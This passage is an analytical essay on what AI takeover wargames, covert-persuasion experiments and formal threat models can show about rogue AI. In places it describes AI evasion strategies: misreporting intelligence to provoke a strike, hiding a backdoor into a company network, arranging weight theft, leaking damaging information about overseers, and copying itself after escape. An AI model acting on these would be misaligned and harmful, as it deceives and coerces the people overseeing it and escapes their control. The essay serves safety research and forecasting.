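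The second experiment more closely resembles a hidden AI with its own agenda. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot covertly argue against users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up over eight weeks. Opinion moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, with a margin of error that reaches down to zero. That shift would move someone in the middle of the range of opinion past about 1.4% of other people. A single open conversation moved opinion about ten times as much, enough to pass about 13%. The researchers found no clear sign that the covert effect grew over time.

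So AI can be more persuasive than most professionals when it argues openly, but it is weak when it has to persuade covertly. This counts against a scenario in which an AI slowly and secretly converts the public. It counts less against the exercise, where the AI has a few powerful targets who ask for its advice every day. A small average effect on thousands of volunteers also doesn't rule out a large effect on one susceptible person in a powerful position.

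An adviser can change a decision without changing anyone's attitudes. Suppose a President intends to strike only if a rival is about to deploy a decisive AI. An AI that prepares the intelligence summary can cause the strike by misreporting the rival's progress. Neither experiment measured this kind of reliance. Researchers could do so by briefing officials on the same crisis, with some briefings deliberately slanted by an AI adviser, and comparing what the officials recommend. One group should have AI advisers from two different developers, because a second opinion is the defence a real government could adopt most easily.

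### One AI or many

A single AI with one will makes the story clear and the role easy to play, but it differs from current AI. Companies run huge numbers of copies of the same model at once, and each copy follows its user's instructions. One reader of the account of the pause variants therefore expected thousands or millions of equally intelligent AIs with separate goals. The reader thought most of an AI's goals would come from its prompt, and the developer's specification would act more as a set of limits.

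AIs with different system prompts did often come into conflict in the exercise, but an organiser replied that computing power is so unevenly distributed that a few factions matter far more than the rest. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres, which all had essentially the same prompt, made up 20% of the world's AI population at first and slightly more than half at one point. The five largest factions controlled roughly 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. The organiser thought it reasonable to picture one to four AI factions, along with many minor AIs that could cause trouble or give warnings.

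These shares are assumptions of the game, but the argument from concentration is sound if the copies in a faction act together. The July 2026 break-in is some evidence for this, since hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together without anyone telling them to. But hundreds of others used the same message board and did not take part, so a faction's nominal size overstates the force it can use.

The number of AIs matters because other AIs may be the best defence against a rogue one. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* discusses the strategy-stealing assumption, an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. If humans have AIs that truly share their goals, those AIs can copy any strategy a rogue AI might use, and the side with more resources should win. According to the post, people probably would not let their AIs copy such strategies. Humans who insist on AIs that carry out only simple,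 predictable orders might lose to an opponent that acts at superhuman speed.

The exercise's figures show how much this restraint could weaken the loyal side. If a rogue faction holds 20% of the world's computing power, loyal AIs hold the other 80%, and safety rules make each loyal processor only a fifth as effective, the loyal side has the equivalent of 16% and is weaker. If its processors are a third as effective, it has the equivalent of nearly 27% and is stronger. If the rogue faction held half of the world's computing power, any rule that made the loyal processors less effective would put the rogue faction ahead. Preventing one developer's AIs from reaching that share may therefore do more for defence than loosening the rules on everyone else's.

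An AI player can also have goals that are neither loyal nor hostile. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a written scenario from AI Futures Project, describes deaths linked to one company's AI that lead the White House to assign more federal staff to oversee every company building such systems. An AI with secret plans would therefore face more oversight because of a rival's mistake, which gives it a reason to report the rival early or help hide the mistake. A single AI player can't easily act out that choice. If three participants each played an AI with a different hidden goal, the players in human roles might gain an informer and would have to decide whether to believe it.

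## What a played game can show about the real world

An exercise with three AI players would produce more varied stories than an exercise with one. Whether those stories would also be better evidence about real AI systems depends on an argument that people who report on games seldom write out. Its strong form has three premises:

1. The rules capture the real causes of what happens.
2. The players choose as the real actors would.
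3. The runs are a fair sample of what could happen.

If all three are true, an outcome that is common in the game is likely in the world. Anyone who becomes more worried about a takeover because the AIs won a run of the AI Futures exercise is relying on all three. Most organisers are more careful. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, rejects the strong argument even for ordinary military games. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, thinks a game can indicate what might happen and why, but can never truly predict it.

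### Rules that have to be fun

Daniel Kokotajlo, who mentored the project that became The Treacherous Turn and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, described the game as "approximately 100% optimized to be fun". The team also put some thought into realism, which Kokotajlo believes made the game more enjoyable. The two aims sometimes coincide, as with an AI that earns points by counting smiles, which is both a plausible case of misalignment and an entertaining character. But a designer will probably leave out an escaped AI that spends three weeks failing identity checks, because it would be dull to play, however plausible. The omissions are mostly tedious failures of this kind, and leaving them out makes escape look easier than it is.

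Open-source computer games such as Endgame: Singularity have an advantage over exercises because anyone can read the code and run it again. Someone who doubts that the covert agencies' suspicion should fade by 0.5% a day can change the figure and have a program play a thousand runs. If the AI survives about as often as before, the figure hardly matters, but if its survival rate jumps from 20% to 70%, researchers should find out how quickly real investigators lose interest.

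When a game's code is closed, players have to accept its rules. In *Seductions of Sim* (The American Prospect, 1994), the writer describes complaining to an eleven-year-old daughter that the city-building game SimCity seemed biased against districts that mix homes with businesses. "It's just the way the game works," she answered. The writer had heard nearly the same thing at the White House while working on President Clinton's health plan. When the writer criticised an assumption in the model that would probably be used to estimate the plan's cost, a colleague advised not bothering, because the budget office wouldn't change its model and the policy would have to adjust.

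Rubel separates games that strictly follow rules from games in which umpires decide what happens. If the rules represent reality well, an analyst can treat a run of a rule-based game as a piece of artificial history and work backwards from the outcome to its causes. Umpires, however, sometimes start from the outcome because the sponsor needs a certain situation by the afternoon, and then work out what must have happened to produce it. Rubel considers umpired games useful for finding defects in plans, but not for seeing "who would win". Endgame: Singularity therefore has a suitable form for providing evidence, but its numbers are poorly supported. Victories and defeats in the AI Futures exercise deserve little weight because a facilitator's rulings helped to produce them.

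Intelligence Rising has dice and scores, but its facilitators must also make many quick rulings. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge small differences in how the three facilitators handled, for example, the nationalisation of a company or the safety of an advanced AI system. A ruling on either can decide a game. The facilitators regularly shared what they had learned, which probably made their rulings more consistent but also made their impressions less independent. Organisers rarely publish individual rulings, so outsiders can't work out how many games would have ended differently under a stricter facilitator.

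The Naval War College's 2000 Global War Game shows how a shortcut by the organisers can turn into a finding. American commanders had to act fast to avoid terrible losses, and the game's directors pressed the small group of experts playing the national leadership to decide quickly. The commanders struck first and won decisively, and the official report praised the speed that computer networks had given them. Rubel, who observed the game, thought the leadership had behaved too unrealistically for the game to support this conclusion. The same thing could happen in an AI exercise if a facilitator short of time lets the President order a worldwide shutdown in one sentence, and the report then describes governments as able to act within hours.

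A facilitator could reduce the problem by writing down the odds and the reason for each contested ruling before rolling the dice. A second facilitator could write down odds independently, so readers could see how much the result depended on who was facilitating.

### Players who are too bold or too careful

According to Rubel, players tend to be more aggressive than they would be in reality because nobody will die, no subordinate objects to being put in danger, and players don't have to plan for anything after the last move. The late attacks in Intelligence Rising fit this description.

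A participant in American crisis games of the early 1960s saw the opposite. In an interview with the broadcaster WGBH, the participant recalls that the organisers wanted to study how a crisis over Berlin might escalate and fed both teams false information to provoke them, but this rarely worked. The senior officials who played were unwilling to do anything they would have considered reckless in real life, and they expected the Soviets to be just as cautious. The first of these games was supposed to examine decisions at the headquarters of the US nuclear bomber force, but in game after game almost nothing happened there.

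Analysts can't correct for the artificiality of a game by assuming that real leaders would be, say, a third less aggressive, because they don't know whether players are more or less aggressive than real leaders would be. The direction of the error may depend on the players' profession. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of RAND's first political-military games in the 1950s, reports that the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons while the social scientists held back. If RAND had invited only one group, it might have obtained a consistent result and never suspected that the result depended on who was playing.

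The two divisions may also have designed their games differently, so this was not a controlled experiment. A better test would give the same scenario and facilitator to several groups each of officials, AI engineers and students. *Parson: What Can you Learn from a Game?* (2007), a blog post, summarises a 1996 chapter in which Edward Parson doubted that researchers could repeat complex simulations often enough, or control them well enough, for most experiments. The post suggests that simple simulations may be more suitable. An experimenter could drop the four-hour story and test one decision, such as whether to disconnect a data centre when the evidence gives only a 60% chance that it hosts a rogue AI.

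Even skilled players can't use a strategy that doesn't occur to them. In Intelligence Rising, players often resisted the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future, although the facilitators could point to the East India Company as a partial precedent. Players with technical backgrounds tended to focus on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business tended to focus on institutions and markets. The designers also overlooked small startups when they gave the company roles to giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and they later acknowledged that startups were producing the most innovative AI.

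The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. This is partly an argument for playing games, because an opponent may think of a move that the planner missed. But a game can't reveal a move that none of its participants think of. Schelling had defended crisis games in a 1964 exchange of drafts with two RAND colleagues, Robert Levine and William Jones. According to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Levine republished the whole exchange in 1991 because the issues still seemed relevant.

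Wargame players can miss strategies that an AI might use, as one reader's objection to *AI 2027* showed. In one of the scenario's endings, the company restrains its misaligned AI in time. The reader objected that the AI could have prepared for this by hiding a way back into the company's network, letting a competitor steal its weights, or leaking damaging information about the people who wanted to restrain it. One of the scenario's authors called this the best objection they had received. The author thought the first two strategies might be riskier for the AI than the third, but admitted that none of the three had come up in the group's wargames, perhaps because of a "lack of imagination on the part of our players". A strategy's absence from those games is therefore weak evidence that a superintelligence wouldn't use it.

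### What four runs or 43 runs can show

Suppose the rules and the players were perfect. If an outcome has the same probability p in every run and the runs are independent, the chance of not seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives the highest value of p that the runs leave open at the 95% confidence level:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With four runs, p is 53%, so an outcome with that probability will be absent from about one in 20 sets of four runs. Similarly, an outcome that appears in all n runs could have a probability as low as 0.05^(1/n).

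| Exercise | Runs | Highest chance per run of an outcome never seen | Lowest chance per run of an outcome always seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa workshop | 1 | 95% | 5% |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 53% | 47% |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 39% | 61% |
| RAND's biological exercises | 10 | 26% | 74% |
| AI Futures exercise | 30 | 10% | 90% |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | 7% | 93% |
| A computer game replayed by a program | 1,000 | 0.3% | 99.7% |

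The players in all four runs of Robot Insurgency wanted a back channel to China about a rogue AI. By this arithmetic, the chance that a fifth group would want one could be as low as 47%. No team delayed deployment over safety in 43 games of Intelligence Rising, but up to 7% of games might still include a delay.

Those limits are too narrow if the runs resemble one another for reasons other than the subject. Intelligence Rising had three facilitators, who led about 14 games each if they are counted equally. Statisticians allow for such clusters by dividing the number of runs by

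1 + (k − 1) × r,

where k is the number of runs in each cluster and r measures how alike they are, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical. With k at 14 and a modest r of 0.2, the 43 games are worth about 12 independent ones, and the 7% limit rises to 22%. The value of r is a guess, and shared networks of players would raise it further.

Rubel advises against giving any weight to how often something happens across different games. He describes a military organisation that trusted a result more the more often it emerged. The organisation was in effect counting the comments of senior experts, many of whom attended game after game and made the same comments each time. Umpires can also cause the event that analysts later count. Rubel imagines two games in which several ships of the same type sink. In the first, they sink because their defences are weak, but in the second, the umpires sink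 them to see how officers handle the reports. Anyone who added the losses together would learn nothing about the ships. Similarly, if a script requires a rogue AI to spread worldwide in every run, counting those runs doesn't show how likely a real one is to spread.

Luck can also dominate a single run. In a training game that Rubel describes, a small fleet crushed a larger one after five rolls in a row came up one or two on a ten-sided die. The odds against this are about 3,000 to one. A player on the losing side protested, "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" Across a thousand repetitions, the result would hardly affect the average, but organisers run most wargames only once.

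More runs would solve that problem, but they would still measure only the game. Let f be how often an outcome occurs in the game, and c the probability that the game is right about everything relevant to that outcome. If the game is wrong, the real chance could be anything from 0 to 100%. The overall chance in the world then lies between

c × f and c × f + (1 − c).

If a program has replayed a game so often that f is known to be 20%, and c is 70%, the range is 14% to 44%, and another million runs wouldn't narrow it. Only evidence from outside the game could narrow the range, such as experiments on whether models can copy themselves or records of how quickly companies notice intruders.

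### Uses that need less from the game

Rubel borrows a classification of uncertainty from John Hanley, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on wargaming. At one end, people know every element of the problem and can solve it like an engineering task. Further along, chance or an opponent's choices affect the result. Hanley calls the far end structural indeterminacy, where people understand too little about the problem to define it in any of those terms. A crisis caused by a rogue AI belongs there. Hanley considers games suitable for such problems because they are also loosely structured.

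A game can be useful without showing what is likely. Lytwyn, in *Understanding Future Conflict Escalation Dynamics with Analytic Gaming*, quotes a 1987 paper in which Schelling described games as a way to "think through critical details under hypothetical circumstances". A single run can reveal a possibility that nobody had considered, even if the players aren't typical. Parson also found that past simulations were valuable mostly for creativity and new insights. He considered a sober, critical debriefing essential because it lets participants dispute the scenario and compare it with what they know.

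A game needs even less realism to reveal a missing plan, because the plan is missing in the real world too. Rubel describes a state emergency agency that learned during a homeland security game that it had to request federal help formally rather than expect it to arrive. That requirement also applies in real disasters. RAND's finding that players had no usable list of machines to shut down is equally sound, however unlikely an attack by rogue agents may be.

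The participant interviewed by WGBH recalled another such discovery. American, British, French and German players tested a new procedure that divided a crisis into three stages and fixed in advance what the allies would do at each. After two and a half days, everyone agreed that its main effect had been to make them argue about which stage they were in instead of what to do next. Proposals such as mutual assured AI malfunction, which depend on states recognising that a rival's AI project has crossed a line, could have the same defect, and a similar game could test this cheaply.

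Sessions that consist mainly of talk can reveal missing plans, but they show less about behaviour under pressure. Rubel doesn't count a session as a wargame if the only data are what participants said. Insiders call such a session a BOGSAT, a "bunch of guys sitting around a table". RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016) is more generous and treats an expert panel discussion as simply a different tool. Its example of real role-playing is a State Department employee, playing another country's government, who became red-faced and gestured as she protested that the United States couldn't do this to her country. The players in Robot Insurgency have roles, but the exercise produces notes on a discussion. Those notes are better evidence of what officials lack than of how they would act when frightened and short of sleep.

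The evidence that games work as training is mixed. Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, credit the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s with helping to train the commanders who won the Pacific war. They also say that a game the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) played in July 2004 didn't seem to help it respond effectively to Hurricane Katrina the following year. Parson was sceptical about using simulations to teach decision makers the essentials of a complex problem. Teaching this way presumes that the designers have understood something true, important and lasting, and that it matters more in practice than what the participants already know. Nobody can promise that about rogue AI yet. Officials can still practise skills that don't depend on the details of the threat, such as deciding with poor information or reaching the right person at a cloud company at a weekend.

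### How games change players' beliefs

Perla and McGrady believe that games work because the brain treats them more like experience than like something read in a book. They cite an experiment in which students read either a factual account of how George Washington became president or one that created suspense about whether he would be elected. Those who read the suspenseful version took longer to confirm that Washington was the first president, although they already knew it. Perla and McGrady admit that this "doesn't prove much", and the students weren't playing a game.

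Perla and McGrady's political example is stronger. In 1998, President Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, a novel about a biological attack, and was so alarmed that he asked intelligence experts to assess its credibility. That March, the White House held a wargame on biological terrorism. Clinton called a special cabinet meeting on the subject in April and then asked Congress to add $294 million to the counterterrorism budget. Nobody can separate the game's effect from that of the novel, which seems to have impressed Clinton more than anything he had heard from officials. If a novel can change minds this way, a game's power to do so is not evidence that its threat model is right. Perla and McGrady acknowledge this danger, writing that players absorb the experience "for good or ill".

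The facilitators of Intelligence Rising also report large changes in players' beliefs. Playing made it seem normal to discuss AI that transforms society, and players' attention usually moved from privacy and disinformation to catastrophe during a game. Many players became humbler about planning after other teams ruined their strategies. The facilitators formed these impressions during and immediately after the games, and a separate study with surveys and interviews was still under way when they published. To find out how much of the change lasts, researchers would need to question players before the game and again six months later, along with similar people who hadn't played.

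They would also need to check whether the new beliefs are more accurate. The designers deliberately made AI progress in the game faster than they expected, and real progress turned out to be closer to the game's pace than to their estimates. Players therefore left with a better idea of the speed of AI than the designers had, but only by luck. If progress had stalled in 2021, the same vivid experience would have misled them.

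### Three past wargames and what followed

The best-known case of an accurate wargame is the Sigma series, which the Pentagon ran from 1962 to 1967 to explore a war in Southeast Asia. The players included the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and General Curtis LeMay. According to the Hoover Institution, the first game of 1964 had one team for the United States and South Vietnam, one for North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and one for communist China. A control group of experts assessed each move and updated the scenario.

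*The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that the Vietnam wargames reached the same result even when the scenario, rules and players changed, which was that bombing North Vietnam would not win the war and would draw the United States into a long, costly conflict. According to the Hoover Institution (2024), the games also correctly predicted when the United States would start bombing and when marines would land at Da Nang. They indicated that the war might require 500,000 troops, a number reached by the end of 1967.

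The games were umpired, however, so by Rubel's standard they couldn't show who would win. LeMay objected that they gave too little weight to air power. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought they emphasised human emotions too much and rational calculations of damage too little. Both were wrong about the war, but their complaint about the method was reasonable. The result depended on what the control group believed bombing would achieve, and in 1964 nobody could tell from the game alone whether that belief was correct.

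Other evidence could have helped, because it supported the control group's assumption without relying on the game. RAND researchers interviewed nearly 150 captured Viet Cong fighters and some defectors, and concluded that the enemy was highly motivated and saw the Americans as new colonialists. When the researchers presented their findings to John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence, he replied that if they were right, "we are fighting on the wrong side of this war". According to the Hoover Institution's account, he couldn't believe them.

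Sigma did change some players' minds. CIA director John McCone and under secretary of state George Ball both wrote that the games had reduced their confidence in bombing. Ball asked the secretary of state in 1964 why the government was still considering air attacks after a game had shown them to be ineffective. But Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to President Johnson. Even the Navy's successful interwar games were slow to change policy. They repeatedly indicated that a fleet sailing to relieve the Philippines would need bases on the islands along the way, yet supporters of a direct dash from Hawaii prevailed until the mid-1930s.

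The US Defense Department held Millennium Challenge 2002 to test new concepts of networked warfare in an imaginary conflict with Iran. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the opposing side. Few details were official, but according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments: War Game Raises Questions* (2002), leaks described how well he had used conventional forces to defeat the futuristic American ones. The Spokesman-Review reports that an adjudicator ruled that Van Riper's attack "wouldn't have happened" in real warfare and refloated all but four of the American ships. Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise, later conceded in its own report that it had restricted Van Riper's side to the point where the ending was scripted, which ensured an American victory.

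Van Riper objected at the time in a secret memo dated 12 August 2002, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, which listed limits on his side's freedom that could distort the evaluation of the new concepts. He had searched the exercise's key documents for the criteria its organisers meant to judge it by, and he labelled his own verdicts as subjective.

The organisers had a defence for refloating the ships. Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on playing the enemy, told The Spokesman-Review that the command had to keep an extremely complex exercise going, and that a fifth of the forces involved were practising live fire on real bases. Sending them home because of a simulated defeat would have been wasteful. Some critics of Van Riper add that the software had placed the American ships unrealistically close to the shore.

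Rubel similarly defends the Japanese umpires who revived a sunken aircraft carrier in a game before the Battle of Midway in 1942. The carrier had sunk because of a very improbable dice roll, though historians often cite its revival as a sign of arrogance. The planners' serious mistake was to ignore somebody who asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet during its attack on Midway. They did not even order more searches where an ambush might come from. Refloating the American fleet in 2002 likewise did little harm as long as the organisers investigated why it had sunk. Scripting a victory was much worse, because the exercise then couldn't show whether the new concepts worked.

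FEMA's 2004 game had the agency practise for a disaster about a year before a similar one happened, but the practice does not seem to have made its response effective. A wargame can therefore simulate the right threat without preparing its players to deal with it.

### Why accurate games are easier to remember

Three cases can't establish how often wargames are right, because they aren't a random sample. Kempster's *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (1985) appeared ten years after the war ended and gave details of the Sigma game from the official who had conducted it. If the game had ended in an easy American victory, a newspaper would have had much less reason to report it in 1985.

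If governments play 500 wargames and each has a 2% chance of closely matching later events by luck, about ten will do so. A book about those ten would make wargaming seem far more reliable than it is. A long game also contains many small predictions, so a few will probably come true. The Sigma games' consistency over several years makes pure luck a weak explanation, but they shared organisers and some assumptions, so they weren't independent confirmations.

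Perla and McGrady call wargaming's record uneven and illustrate this with examples rather than a count. A count would need a full list of games, including classified and forgotten ones. The organisers of AI exercises could start such a list now by writing down, before each run, anything they expect to learn about the real world, then publishing the entry whether or not it turns out to be right. Schneider would probably object to using the list to rank games, since she warns against judging a game by the accuracy of its predictions. But without a list, people who want to use a game as a forecast can judge only from the famous successes.

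### What a formal threat model adds

RAND's 2016 essay argues that designing a game forces people to spell out their theory and turn its ideas into variables. A designer who has done this is partway to a formal threat model. The designer still needs to give each step a probability, support it with evidence, and say what observation would show that it is wrong.

| Step | Evidence a threat model could use | Observation that would count against it |
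|---|---|---|
| The AI escapes unnoticed | Tests of monitors, reports of real incidents | Monitors keep catching nearly every attempt as models improve |
| It copies itself to other machines | Replication experiments on defended servers | Success falls to almost nothing on servers with ordinary defences |
| Its copies multiply faster than people remove them | Agents' earnings, detection times | Test populations die out when defenders search for them |
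| Some copies survive a deliberate search | Worm cleanups, shutdown drills | Drills find every hidden copy within days |

Suppose an analyst gives these steps probabilities of 30%, 50%, 20% and 40%, each assuming the earlier steps have happened. The overall probability is 1.2%. If the analyst then raises the second step to 80% because of a new experiment, the overall probability becomes about 1.9%. Another analyst whose overall figure is 12% can compare the two lists and find the step that accounts for most of the difference. Players who disagree with a facilitator's ruling on a takeover usually can't do this, because the ruling combines all the steps in one judgement.

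The chance of each step depends on the steps before it. An AI that has escaped from a well-guarded laboratory is probably more capable than most, so its chance of copying itself should be higher than the average for all AI systems. Multiplying the average chances for each step would therefore underestimate the danger.

Forecasters can also score their estimates afterwards. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave a 90% chance to an event that never happened scores 0.81, while someone who said 50% scores 0.25. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to manage simplified replication by the end of 2026. That forecast includes a test and a date, so people could score it if it also had a probability, but they can't score the claim that a superintelligence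 would find some way to win.

A formal threat model can still be badly wrong. Its probabilities may be guesses, and it can't include a step that nobody has thought of. Games can help with the second problem by giving analysts new steps to examine. A good one to start with would be the *AI 2027* reader's suggestion that an AI might hide a way back into the company's network before anyone restrains it. A company could ask one team to hide such an entrance in a copy of its network and time how long another team takes to find it.
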